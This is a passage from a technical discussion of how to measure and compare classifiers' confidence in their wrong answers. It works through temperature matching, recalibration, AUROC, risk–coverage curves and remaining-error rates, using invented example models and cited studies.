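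The share of a model's errors that are confident also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. This share is 99.0% for both Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. But Grok is wrong on 6.8% of the questions and Llama on 32.6%, so Grok gives a confident wrong answer to about 7% of all questions and Llama to about 32%.

A model can be well calibrated and still have a high share of confident errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 without its thinking mode has the lowest ECE of the 16 models, with an accuracy of 94.0% and an average confidence of 0.931, yet 96.4% of its errors have a confidence of 0.8 or above. Debnath and colleagues rightly conclude that a low ECE doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

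### When accuracy falls but confidence doesn't

In the comparisons so far, differences in average confidence often make one model look safer than it is. Such a difference can also reveal a real danger when an evaluator tests the same network on two sets of inputs, because the network's design, training and temperature stay the same and can't explain the change in confidence.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a test of subtype robustness, which measures how well a classifier labels new kinds of object that belong to classes it was trained on. For example, a network trained to label aeroplanes and cars as "vehicle", and birds and cats as "animal", could be tested on ships and deer. They chose 25 broad types of object and found that accuracy was lower on subtypes missing from the training data, but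 they didn't measure confidence.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, added that measurement. They trained five network designs on several image collections, keeping some subtypes of each broad class out of training. The results for one design, ResNet-50, are typical:

| Image collection | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Average confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
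|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 broad types | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5% → 21.7% |
| Living things, 17 types | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5% → 27.6% |
| Man-made things, 26 types | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4% → 26.5% |
| Species in 25 biological orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3% → 19.3% |

Confidence falls in every row, but by much less than accuracy. The effect is smallest for the biological orders, where the training data included more than 3,400 species.

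These averages set limits on misplaced confidence per input, e × m0. Since m1 can't exceed 1, e × m0 must be at least μ − a. For the unseen ImageNet subtypes, this is 0.823 − 0.607 = 0.216, and dividing by the error rate of 0.393 gives an m0 of at least 0.55. For the seen subtypes, e × m0 can't be more than the error rate, 0.090. Misplaced confidence per input is therefore more than twice as high on unseen subtypes as on seen ones, although the network's average confidence is lower.

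Confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well on unseen subtypes. AUROC falls by 0.05 for the biological orders and by 0.15 to 0.18 on the other collections. AURC becomes 2.3 to 18 times as high, so a system that acts on the same share of inputs lets through many more errors.

Su and colleagues then asked whether confidence responds this weakly whenever accuracy falls. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to images of seen subtypes and adjusted the severity until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. They averaged over every corruption that could produce the required loss, to avoid choosing a convenient one. Corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes.

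The difference was in the same direction on all four collections in this test, although only three kinds of corruption were mild enough for the biological orders. ResNet-50's confidence drops when an image looks damaged, but drops much less on a clear photograph of an unfamiliar kind of object. This fits Li and Hoiem's finding that confident errors were much more common on unfamiliar breeds of cats and dogs.

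Testing with corrupted images can make a network's confidence look more responsive to its mistakes than it will be in use. A wildlife camera might take a well-lit photo of a species missing from the network's training data. The image would look normal, and the network's confidence would drop little when it misidentified the animal.

Su and colleagues corrected average confidence after training, using held-out images of seen subtypes. This reduced the extra calibration error on unseen subtypes, and starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the overconfidence, but neither removed the problem. Standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs flagged the unseen subtypes only weakly. An evaluator who expects new subtypes in use can keep some known ones out of training and report accuracy, average confidence and m0 separately for those subtypes.

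## Corrections that make the comparison fair

Before comparing two different networks, an evaluator has to remove the difference in their average confidence. Model B, an invented and less confident rival to Model A, shows how well the available corrections work. It answers the same 10,000 inputs:

| Confidence | Inputs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 | 95% |
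| 0.65 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B's average confidence is 0.81, while A's is 0.952. B's m0 is (400 × 0.85 + 600 × 0.65) / 1,000 = 0.73, well below A's 0.838. Anyone who compared the two on m0 alone would choose B.

Preferring B for its lower m0 would be a mistake. Suppose a reviewer has time to check the 2,000 least confident answers. With A, the reviewer sees 800 errors and the system acts on the other 200. With B, the reviewer sees 600 and the system acts on 400. A does at least as well as B however many answers the reviewer checks. B's m0 is lower only because B is underconfident: its answers with confidence 0.85 are right 95% of the time, and those with confidence 0.65 are right 70% of the time. A working correction should therefore rank A ahead of B.

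### Subtracting and dividing

The simplest correction subtracts misplaced confidence from average confidence:

μ − m0.

A larger difference, μ − m0, is better. It is 0.114 for A and 0.080 for B, which correctly ranks A above B. The difference equals a × (m1 − m0), the separation term from the identity for average confidence. If a network's confidence drops by 0.10 on every answer, μ and m0 both drop by 0.10 and the difference does not change. But if every confidence is halved, the difference is halved too, even though the answers keep their order.

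Dividing fixes that problem, since a common factor cancels:

m0 / μ.

A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means the network is as confident in its wrong answers as in its answers overall. The ratio is 0.880 for A and 0.901 for B, so A is again better, but by a smaller margin.

This ratio is closely related to a published measure. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose confidence-weighted accuracy (cwA), the share of a network's total confidence that falls on right answers:

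cwA = a × m1 / μ.

The rest of the confidence falls on errors. Because a × m1 + e × m0 = μ,

1 − cwA = (μ − a × m1) / μ = e × m0 / μ.

Dividing by the error rate then gives m0 / μ = (1 − cwA) / (1 − a). The ratio is therefore the confidence-weighted error rate divided by the ordinary error rate. Errors make up 10% of the answers for both A and B, but they account for 8.8% of A's total confidence and 9.0% of B's.

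Martin-Maroto and colleagues also report a "gain", the share of the distance from accuracy to 100% that confidence weighting covers. Whenever cwA is at least as high as accuracy, the gain is exactly 1 − m0 / μ, so readers can turn their results into ratios. In a simulation of perfectly calibrated answers with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gain was 33.2%. When the confidences lay in a narrow band around 0.90, it was only 3.8%. The formula for a calibrated classifier's m0 explains this. Dividing it by μ gives

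m0 / μ = 1 − Var(c) / (μ × (1 − μ)),

so the ratio is close to 1 whenever confidence hardly varies. A high ratio shows that confidence carries little information, which is a different fault from poor calibration.

A low ratio doesn't rule out dangerous overconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 15 real data sets. The average gain was 17.6%, which corresponds to an average m0 / μ of 0.824. They then applied isotonic regression, which replaces the confidences with a rising step function fitted to held-out examples. The average ratio improved to 0.776, but the calibrated size ratio now indicated overconfidence on 11 of the 15 data sets, up from 6. If every held-out answer on the top step is right, isotonic regression sets the confidence there to exactly 1, even for later answers that turn out to be wrong. An error at 1 adds hardly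 more to m0 than an error at 0.95, so the ratio is almost the same in both cases.

### Removing the floor

Both μ and m0 include the floor of 1/K, which is the same for every network on the task. A third correction subtracts it before dividing:

(m0 − 1/K) / (μ − 1/K).

With the floor removed, the ratio is 0.338 / 0.452 = 0.748 for A and 0.23 / 0.31 = 0.742 for B. Lower is better, so this correction wrongly puts B slightly ahead.

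Removing the floor does correct for one kind of change, in which every confidence moves the same fraction of the way towards 1/K. Label smoothing would cause this change in a network that learned its smoothed targets perfectly. With α = 0.1, smoothing lowers the calibrated Model A's μ from 0.90 to 0.86 and its m0 from 0.675 to 0.658. The plain ratio rises from 0.750 to 0.765, while the ratio without the floor stays at 0.44.

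A change of temperature is neither an equal cut, nor a common factor, nor an even shrinkage towards the floor. It moves confidences near 1 and near 1/K by little and those in between by more. None of these three corrections is immune to it:

| | A, T = 1 | A, T = 2 | A, T = 4 | B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ − m0 (higher is better) | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.104 | 0.080 |
| m0 / μ (lower is better) | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.856 | 0.901 |
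| The same without the floor (lower is better) | 0.748 | 0.597 | 0.536 | 0.742 |

As the temperature rises, A's difference and plain ratio get better and then worse. The ratio without the floor keeps falling towards a limit of 0.51. Like raw m0, it is biased towards less confident networks, which is why B scores better on it.

Temperature can also reverse the correct verdicts. If a team released Model A at T = 0.7, its difference would be 0.072 and its ratio 0.926, both worse than B's, so subtracting or dividing gives the right answer for A and B at T = 1 partly by luck.

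### Matching average confidence to accuracy

A safer approach is to adjust both networks before computing m0:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on held-out labelled inputs.
2. Find the temperature at which its average confidence on those inputs equals that accuracy.
3. Apply this temperature to the network's raw scores on the test set, and compute m0 from the new confidences.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, call the second step expectation consistency. Average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so it equals accuracy at exactly one temperature for any network that does better than chance but isn't perfect. A search by repeated halving finds that temperature. Model A has an accuracy of 0.90. Its average confidence is too high at T = 1 (0.952) and too low at T = 2 (0.860). At the midpoint, T = 1.5,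 it is 0.907, still slightly too high, so the answer lies between 1.5 and 2. A few more steps lead to T ≈ 1.58.

At that temperature, A's m0 is 0.755. Model B is underconfident, so it needs a temperature below 1, about 0.62, which raises its m0 from 0.73 to 0.815. Matching therefore reverses the raw ranking and puts A ahead.

The temperature at which a team released its network no longer affects the comparison. Dividing the scores by one temperature and then by another is the same as dividing them once by the product, so the search finds a different second temperature and arrives at the same confidences. Since A and B now have the same average confidence, the difference and both ratios must rank them in the same order as m0 does.

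Once average confidence is matched to accuracy, a classifier's average confidence when right (m1) also becomes redundant, because it follows from the accuracy (a) and the matched average confidence when wrong (m0). The identity behind Wenger and colleagues' theorem becomes e × m0 = a × (1 − m1), where e is the error rate, so m1 = 1 − e × m0 / a. This gives 0.916 for A and 0.909 for B.

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, compared four handwritten-digit classifiers with outputs between −1 and 1. To turn the outputs into confidences, they multiplied them by a constant (an inverse temperature) before applying the softmax. They argued that the constant should make average confidence match performance on the test set. If every output were perfect, 1 for the chosen digit and −1 for the other nine, an average confidence of 0.985 would require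 a constant of about 3.2. The real outputs weren't perfect, and the four networks needed constants of 4.7, 4.6, 4 and 26. Using the same constant for all four would have given them very different average confidences, even though their error rates were all between 1.4% and 1.8%.

Krotov and Hopfield nevertheless used 3.2 throughout their main comparison, on nonsense images that some of the networks labelled as digits with high confidence. They report similar results when each network has its own constant. Anyone who publishes a comparison at a single temperature would find the same check useful.

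Clarté and colleagues' experiments suggest how much temperature distorts ordinary comparisons. Four networks classifying the same photographs into a hundred classes needed temperatures of 1.16, 1.44, 1.79 and 2.28 to bring their average confidence down to their accuracy. Comparing their raw m0 values would, in effect, compare networks at four different temperatures.

Many published results already include temperature scaling. Across eight image networks, its T was always within 0.14 of the T that makes average confidence equal accuracy, and the two methods had nearly the same effect on calibration. For A and B, ordinary temperature scaling would give A an m0 of 0.78 and B an m0 of 0.82, so the conclusion is the same. But it would leave average confidence at 0.918 for A and 0.905 for B, and part of the remaining difference in m0 would come from that gap in average confidence.

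### What matching leaves behind

The temperature is an estimate, so the matched m0 has an extra source of error. With 1,000 held-out inputs, chance variation would typically shift A's or B's figure by about 0.01. That is too little to explain the difference of 0.06 between them, but it might explain a difference of 0.02. An evaluator who uses the bootstrap should redraw the held-out inputs and repeat the search each time.

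A single temperature also can't correct every level of confidence. After matching, A's two confidence levels are 0.948 and 0.706, while its accuracies at those levels are 0.975 and 0.60. A is now underconfident in its surer answers and overconfident in the rest. These errors cancel in the average, but A's ECE only falls from 0.052 to 0.043.

Full recalibration goes further and replaces each confidence level with the accuracy measured at that level. For A, this gives the calibrated version from earlier, with an m0 of 0.675. B's levels become 0.95 and 0.70, giving an m0 of 0.80. The gap between the models grows from 0.06 to 0.125 because matching had left A's lower level too high. After full recalibration, m0 depends only on accuracy and on how well confidence separates easier inputs from harder ones.

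But A and B have only two confidence levels each, with thousands of answers at each level. Real confidences take many values, so an evaluator has to group them or fit a curve. Groups with few answers give unreliable accuracies, and isotonic regression can produce the confidences of exactly 1 described above. Matching a single temperature needs much less data, so it is usually the better default. Full recalibration can serve as a check when the held-out set is large.

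Neither method changes the floor, so a matched m0 of 0.60 still means something different with two classes than with a hundred. Both methods also describe a network after adjustment. If an operator has to run B unadjusted and with a fixed threshold, the relevant behaviour is B's at T = 1.

### Comparing only the order of the answers

AUROC avoids the scale of confidence by using only the order. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A gives 0.99 confidence to 7,800 of its 9,000 right answers, a proportion of 0.867, and 0.80 confidence to 0.80 of its wrong answers. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 0.867 × 0.80 = 0.693 of pairs. The two tie in another 0.280, which adds 0.140, so the AUROC is 0.833. Model B's AUROC is 0.722, so A does better on this measure.

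A correction does not change AUROC if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence, multiplying them all by the same factor, and shrinking them all towards the floor each preserve this order. Temperature scaling also preserves it when there are two classes.

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, give a real example of scores that move while the order hardly changes. They measure confidence by the robust radius, the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. They trained one design in three ways:

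| Training | Median radius, right answers | Median radius, wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reverse adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Reverse adversarial training alters each training image to make it easier instead of harder. It cuts the typical score on errors to about a quarter of its ordinary value, but it cuts the scores on right answers almost as much, and errors are no easier to find. In a table of scores on errors alone, this would look like a great improvement. The result isn't general, because in another network design, training on harder images and training on easier ones both raised AUROC. RAT, the method that gives the paper its name, makes training images harder if the network classifies them correctly and easier if it doesn't. In a 110-layer image network, RAT raised the AUROC of ordinary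 softmax confidence from 0.924 to 0.941.

### Why temperature can reorder answers

With more than two classes, temperature can change the order of answers from different inputs. The confidence in an answer is

c = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−d / T) over the other classes),

where d is the lead of the winning raw score over each other class. With two classes there is a single lead, so the answer with the larger lead has the higher confidence at every T. With more classes, the result depends on how the leads combine. At a low temperature, the nearest rival dominates the sum. At a high temperature, all the rivals count about equally.

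*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Two of the images in it are V, with shares of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and W, with shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20.

| | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for V | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| Confidence for W | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |

When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.3, V's confidence rises less than W's because V's second most likely class is close in probability to its first. W has no close second, so its confidence passes V's. If the answer for V is right and the one for W is wrong, the pair is ordered correctly at T = 1 but wrongly at T = 0.3, which lowers AUROC.

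In practice the effect is usually small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested three network designs on photographs in a hundred classes. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left E-AURC largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved E-AURC the most, because it can reorder the answers using information missing from a single network's scores. Still, an evaluator can't assume the effect is zero, which is why *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC both before and after temperature scaling. Comparing AUROC at each network's matched temperature, as well as at T = 1, takes no extra data.

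Some recalibration methods do more harm to the order of answers by confidence. Histogram binning sorts the answers into perhaps ten groups and gives each group one confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowers AUROC. Answers in the same group are now tied, so a threshold can no longer separate them. An evaluator should therefore compute AUROC from the original confidences, even when using the matched or recalibrated ones to compute m0.

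### Errors at the top of the order

AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so a few very confident errors have little effect on it. Suppose networks H and J each make 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers. When each network's answers are ranked by confidence, 50 of H's errors rank above every right answer and the other 950 rank below every right answer. J's errors all rank above the same 450 right answers and below the other 8,550. Both networks have an AUROC of 0.95. An operator who can't tolerate any errors can set a threshold for J that rejects all 1,000 errors and only 450 right answers, but would have to reject every answer from H.

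Yan and Weng also report FPR95, the share of right answers that a system rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of the errors. FPR95 depends on the errors with high confidence, while AUROC averages over all errors. In the 110-layer network, ordinary training and OpenMix, a method that also trains on unrelated images, gave nearly equal AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.921. But to reject 95% of errors, the ordinary network had to reject 38% of its right answers and the OpenMix network 29%. There were only three runs, and the 38% figure had a standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller.

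On ImageNet, the difference was smaller but more consistent. OpenMix had an AUROC of 0.867 and an FPR95 of 45.4%, and RAT had an AUROC of 0.868 and an FPR95 of 47.4%, with standard deviations of under one point.

But FPR95 excludes the most confident 5% of errors. In H, those are the 50 dangerous ones, so H has an FPR95 of 0% and J has 5%. H scores better, even though an operator who can't tolerate errors couldn't use it. For Model A, FPR95 excludes 50 of the 200 errors at 0.99. An operator who worries about those needs a stricter cutoff, and many more errors in the test set to estimate it.

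### Fewer errors can still look worse

All these corrections account for differences in confidence, but not for differences in which errors remain. An example is Model A2, which is Model A with 600 of its 800 errors at 0.80 confidence corrected.

| | A | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Raw m0 | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.730 |
| μ − m0 (higher is better) | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
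| m0 / μ | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.901 |
| m0 / μ without the floor | 0.748 | 0.874 | 0.742 |
| m0 after matching | 0.755 | 0.909 | 0.815 |
| m0 after full recalibration | 0.675 | 0.938 | 0.800 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.833 | 0.656 | 0.722 |

A2 comes last on every line except accuracy, because its remaining errors are the more confident ones.

Matching makes the comparison less favorable to A2. A2 has to reach an average confidence of 0.96 instead of 0.90, so its temperature drops to about 0.90 and its m0 rises. Full recalibration is even less favorable. A2's answers at 0.80 are now right 90% of the time, so its recalibrated levels are 0.975 and 0.90, which are both high. The result is correct, since A2's confidence is a weaker guide to which of its answers are wrong, but an operator would still prefer A2.

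Rabanser and Papernot point out that AUROC can rise while accuracy at a given coverage falls, so choosing networks by AUROC can favour the wrong one. Multiplying each network's matched m0 by its error rate e corrects for this, giving 0.076 for A, 0.036 for A2 and 0.082 for B, which ranks all three correctly. Confidence-weighted accuracy also ranks them correctly, at 0.912, 0.962 and 0.910, but A's lead over B is only 0.002, less than the 0.005 change in A's score when its temperature goes from 1 to 2. Both measures mostly reflect accuracy, as e × m0 did for Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers.

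### The same problem in forecasting, medicine and psychology

Researchers in other fields met these difficulties earlier. In forecasting, the quantity m1 − m0 is known as the slope, or discrimination slope. The psychologist J. Frank Yates made it part of a breakdown of the Brier score in 1982. Applied to a classifier's confidence in its own answers, his breakdown reads

Brier score = a × e + Var(c) + (μ − a)² − 2 × a × e × (m1 − m0).

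For Model A, this is 0.0900 + 0.0058 + 0.0027 − 0.0228 = 0.0757, and for Model B it is 0.0900 + 0.0064 + 0.0081 − 0.0160 = 0.0885. Model A has the better score because lower is better.

The formula shows why the slope can mislead on its own but is safe to use as part of the Brier score. A network can increase its slope by spreading its confidences further apart, but this also increases Var(c) and may move average confidence away from accuracy. Unlike the slope, the Brier score penalizes both changes. For example, raising Model A's temperature from 1 to 2 increases its slope from 0.127 to 0.161 without changing its answers or their order.

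Medical statisticians use the slope to decide whether a new blood test or other marker improves a prediction of disease. The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) is how much the slope rises when they add the marker to the prediction. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers*, argue that relying on the IDI "is not always safe". They used cancer data and simulations to compare it with two older measures, the ROC area and the Brier score. They say that nobody can inflate the older measures, by accident or on purpose.

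The same warning applies to the net reclassification index, which is higher when a new model raises the predicted risk of patients who turn out to have the disease and lowers it for the others. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The net reclassification index (NRI)*, proved that a badly fitted model can show an improvement on this index when a marker that contains no information is added. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* takes a less strict view and accepts the IDI as a measure if the models are well calibrated. This condition is the medical equivalent of matching or recalibrating models before comparing them.

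Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure how well people know whether they are right. Some people give high confidence ratings to everything, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that such response biases can distort simple correlations between confidence and accuracy. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including m1 − m0 and the equivalent of AUROC, on large collections of human answers to two-choice questions. He recoded people's ratings towards the top or the bottom of the scale to see whether each measure depends on average confidence, and he compared easy and hard questions to see whether it depends on skill. An ideal measure would not change in either case.

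| Measure | Effect of easier questions | Effect of higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| m1 − m0 | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| m1 − m0, divided by its expected value | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| m1 − m0, minus its expected value | −0.55 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| AUROC, divided by its expected value | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| meta-d′ / d′ | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The effects are in standard deviations. The expected value is what signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, predicts from how well the person does the task. The ratios divide by this value rather than by μ, so they mainly correct for skill. They do that fairly well, while subtracting it overcorrects. Dividing AUROC by its expected value also almost removes the effect of average confidence, but dividing m1 − m0 by its expected value leaves most of that effect.

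AUROC depends on average confidence even though it uses only the order of the confidence ratings. Recoding ratings on a short scale probably merges some of them and creates ties, as histogram binning does to a network's confidences.

Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect. Correcting a measure can also make it less repeatable. When people took the test on different days, with 400 questions a day, m1 − m0 had a reliability of 0.75, while meta-d′ / d′ had 0.42. Retraining the same network design could cause similar variation. Evaluators could also borrow one of his checks, in which he lowered the confidence of a few right answers, raised that of a few wrong ones, and confirmed that every measure got worse. If a corrected measure doesn't get worse after such a change, it isn't measuring how well confidence identifies errors.

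### Which correction removes what

| Correction | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| μ − m0 | An equal cut to every confidence | Temperature, differences in accuracy, which errors remain |
| m0 / μ | A common factor in every confidence | Temperature, the floor, which errors remain |
| (m0 − 1/K) / (μ − 1/K) | The floor, and even shrinkage towards it | Temperature, with a bias towards less confident networks, and which errors remain |
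| m0 after matching average confidence to accuracy | Temperature, and overconfidence or underconfidence on average | Poor calibration at particular levels, the floor, which errors remain |
| m0 after full recalibration | Poor calibration at every level, given enough data | The floor, which errors remain |
| AUROC | Every change that keeps the answers in order | Small reorderings by temperature with three or more classes, a few very confident errors, which errors remain |

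## What to report for a safety decision

An operator can't decide whether to install a network from a fair ranking of two networks alone, because the decision also depends on how the system uses the network's confidence. In some systems, the relevant measure is confidence in wrong answers, uncorrected for average confidence.

### Fixed thresholds and adjustable ones

Some systems act on every answer whose raw confidence reaches a number written into their software or into a contract. If nobody can change that number or the network's temperature, a less confident network really does behave differently. Models A and B would do the following at four fixed thresholds:

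| Threshold | A acts on | A's errors | B acts on | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 8,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 0.60 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

At 0.90, B makes no unreviewed errors because all its answers go to a reviewer. At 0.75, the system acts on 600 fewer errors with B than with A, but sends 1,400 more right answers to a reviewer. An operator who has to use a threshold of 0.75 might reasonably choose B if errors do serious harm and reviews take little effort, but the same operator should choose A at 0.82.

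If the operator can set a threshold for each network, the fair comparison is at equal coverage, where coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts. At 80% coverage, A makes 200 errors and B makes 400. The networks need different thresholds to reach this coverage (for example, 0.99 for A and 0.85 for B), but that doesn't matter to the people affected by the errors.

An operator may instead start from a limit on errors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports coverage at a target risk, which is the share of answers a system can accept while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit. With a limit of 3%, A can accept 80% of its answers, because only 2.5% of those are wrong. B can accept none, because even its more confident answers are wrong 5% of the time.

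### Remaining errors and remaining right answers

Two rates describe a system at a given threshold t. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend them in a set of templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory:

- remaining error rate (RER) = wrong answers with c ≥ t, divided by all inputs
- remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = right answers with c ≥ t, divided by all inputs

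RER and RAR add up to the coverage. At a threshold of 0.90, A has an RER of 2.0% and an RAR of 78%, while both are zero for B. RER is a share of all inputs, so it is lower than the 2.5% error rate among A's accepted answers.

RER counts every answer below the threshold as harmless, which is right only if the fallback is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down and stops when its confidence is low. They also point out that a system can get an RER of zero by never being certain, which here means a car that doesn't move. They therefore want requirements to set both a maximum RER and a minimum RAR. At a threshold of 0.90, B meets any maximum RER but fails any minimum RAR above zero.

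They also explain why a requirement shouldn't name a confidence threshold. In experiments they discuss, a network trained to output its own confidence usually gave lower confidences than an ensemble, but the trade-off between RER and RAR was similar. The learned confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well at a threshold of around 0.7, and the ensemble did so at around 0.9. Requiring 0.9 for both would have treated two similar systems very differently. The requirement should instead specify the two rates, and engineers should look for a new threshold that meets them every time they train or retrain the network.

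Some methods in those experiments reached an RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1% on German traffic signs. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as evidence that such requirements are feasible, though they say performance would have to improve a lot for real use.

### The risk–coverage curve

If nobody has chosen a threshold yet, an evaluator can plot the risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among accepted answers at each level of coverage. A's error rate is 2.5% at every coverage up to 80%, if the system picks at random among equally confident answers, and then climbs to 10% at full coverage. B's error rate is 5% up to 80% coverage and also ends at 10%. A's curve is below B's until they meet at full coverage, so A is at least as good as B for every operator who can choose a threshold.

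Real curves often cross, and researchers then compare the area under them (AURC), where lower is better. The AURC is 0.033 for A, 0.055 for B and 0.027 for A2, the version of A with 600 errors corrected. A2 ranks last of the three by AUROC but first by AURC, because AURC also depends on the number of errors.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for this reason. They compared ConfidNet, which adds a trained estimate of confidence, with a method that averages 50 runs of a network with random parts switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on small photographs, but averaging made the classifier more accurate. Averaging had the better AURC, where lower is better, scoring 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073 with a hundred classes and leading slightly with ten.

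The same study supports keeping ordinary softmax confidence as the default. None of the more elaborate methods beat softmax-based scores across the realistic range of tests, although some did better on images from classes absent from the training data.

Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace a flaw in AURC to errors with very high confidence. At low coverage the system has accepted few answers, so one error makes up a large share of them. If only the most confident of 10,000 answers is wrong, the error rate starts at 100%, then falls to 50% after two answers and 33% after three. That error adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. The extra penalty comes from coverages at which nobody would run the system, which is a problem even for someone who wants confident errors penalized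 heavily.

Traub and colleagues replace the error rate among accepted answers with accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which is RER, and average it over every coverage. With this measure, AUGRC, the top error counts only twice as much as one in the middle. It also has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × e + e² / 2.

For A this is 0.167 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.020. It is 0.030 for B and 0.014 for A2, so the order is the same as with AURC. A network whose confidence is unrelated to its errors would get e / 2, or 0.050 at A's accuracy.

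*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two scores come from the same classifier, a and e are the same for both, so the formula implies that AUGRC must rank the scores exactly as AUROC does. Reporting both figures therefore gives only one piece of evidence, though it looks like two.

The area under the whole curve cannot replace the figures at the coverage an operator will use. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports a test in which one score did better over the whole curve but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although neither difference was statistically clear. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that can do best at coverages of 50% to 70% and have a good area, but still be worse at 80%.

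Pooling answers from several networks can also let differences in average confidence affect the curve again. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained five networks on different parts of the data and gave each its own temperature. A pooled ranking mixes five confidence scales, so its AURC can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate AURCs. The paper bases its conclusions on the separate AURCs.

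### Is it safer to be underconfident?

Some researchers would still choose B. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, argue that overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence. They take the idea from target tracking, where software estimates a moving object's position from noisy measurements. A tracker that underestimates its uncertainty gives new measurements too little weight, and its estimate can drift away from the object. In their example of a classifier that decides whether an aircraft can land safely, confidence in the wrong answer could be fatal, which is much worse than doubt about the right one.

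Their measure, the entropic calibration difference (ECD), is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In a two-class task, each confidence level contributes

share of inputs × (c − accuracy at that level) × ln(c / (1 − c)).

The logarithm gives a mismatch more weight at high confidence. ECD is 0.11 for A and −0.14 for B, so B is safer by this measure.

This preference makes sense when people read the raw number or when the threshold is fixed. But Sumler and colleagues acknowledge that an underconfident classifier is likely to be over-cautious and so statistically inefficient, and the preference sets no limit on underconfidence. If a two-class classifier reports 0.5 for every answer, the logarithm is zero and so is its ECD. They describe this result as safely calibrated, but the operator can't use such a classifier to decide anything. A minimum RAR would expose this problem.

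### Can the operator take the confidence at face value?

The calibrated size ratio (CSR) of Martin-Maroto and colleagues tests for overconfidence without rewarding caution in itself. It is the sum of 1 / (1 − c) over the errors, where c is the confidence in each wrong answer, divided by the number of inputs N. Its expected value is 1 under perfect calibration, because an answer with confidence c has a 1 − c chance of being wrong and adds 1 / (1 − c) to the sum if it is, so each input adds 1 on average.

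Model A's CSR is 2.4. For B it is

(400 / 0.15 + 600 / 0.35) / 10,000 = 0.44,

which means that B makes fewer than half the errors its confidences would lead one to expect, when errors count in this way.

CSR has a direct link to m0. The function 1 / (1 − c) curves upwards, so its average over the errors can't be less than its value at their average confidence. Two errors at 0.5 and 0.9, for instance, have values of 2 and 10, which average 6, while the value at their mean confidence of 0.7 is only 3.3. Multiplying the average by the error rate gives

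CSR ≥ e / (1 − m0).

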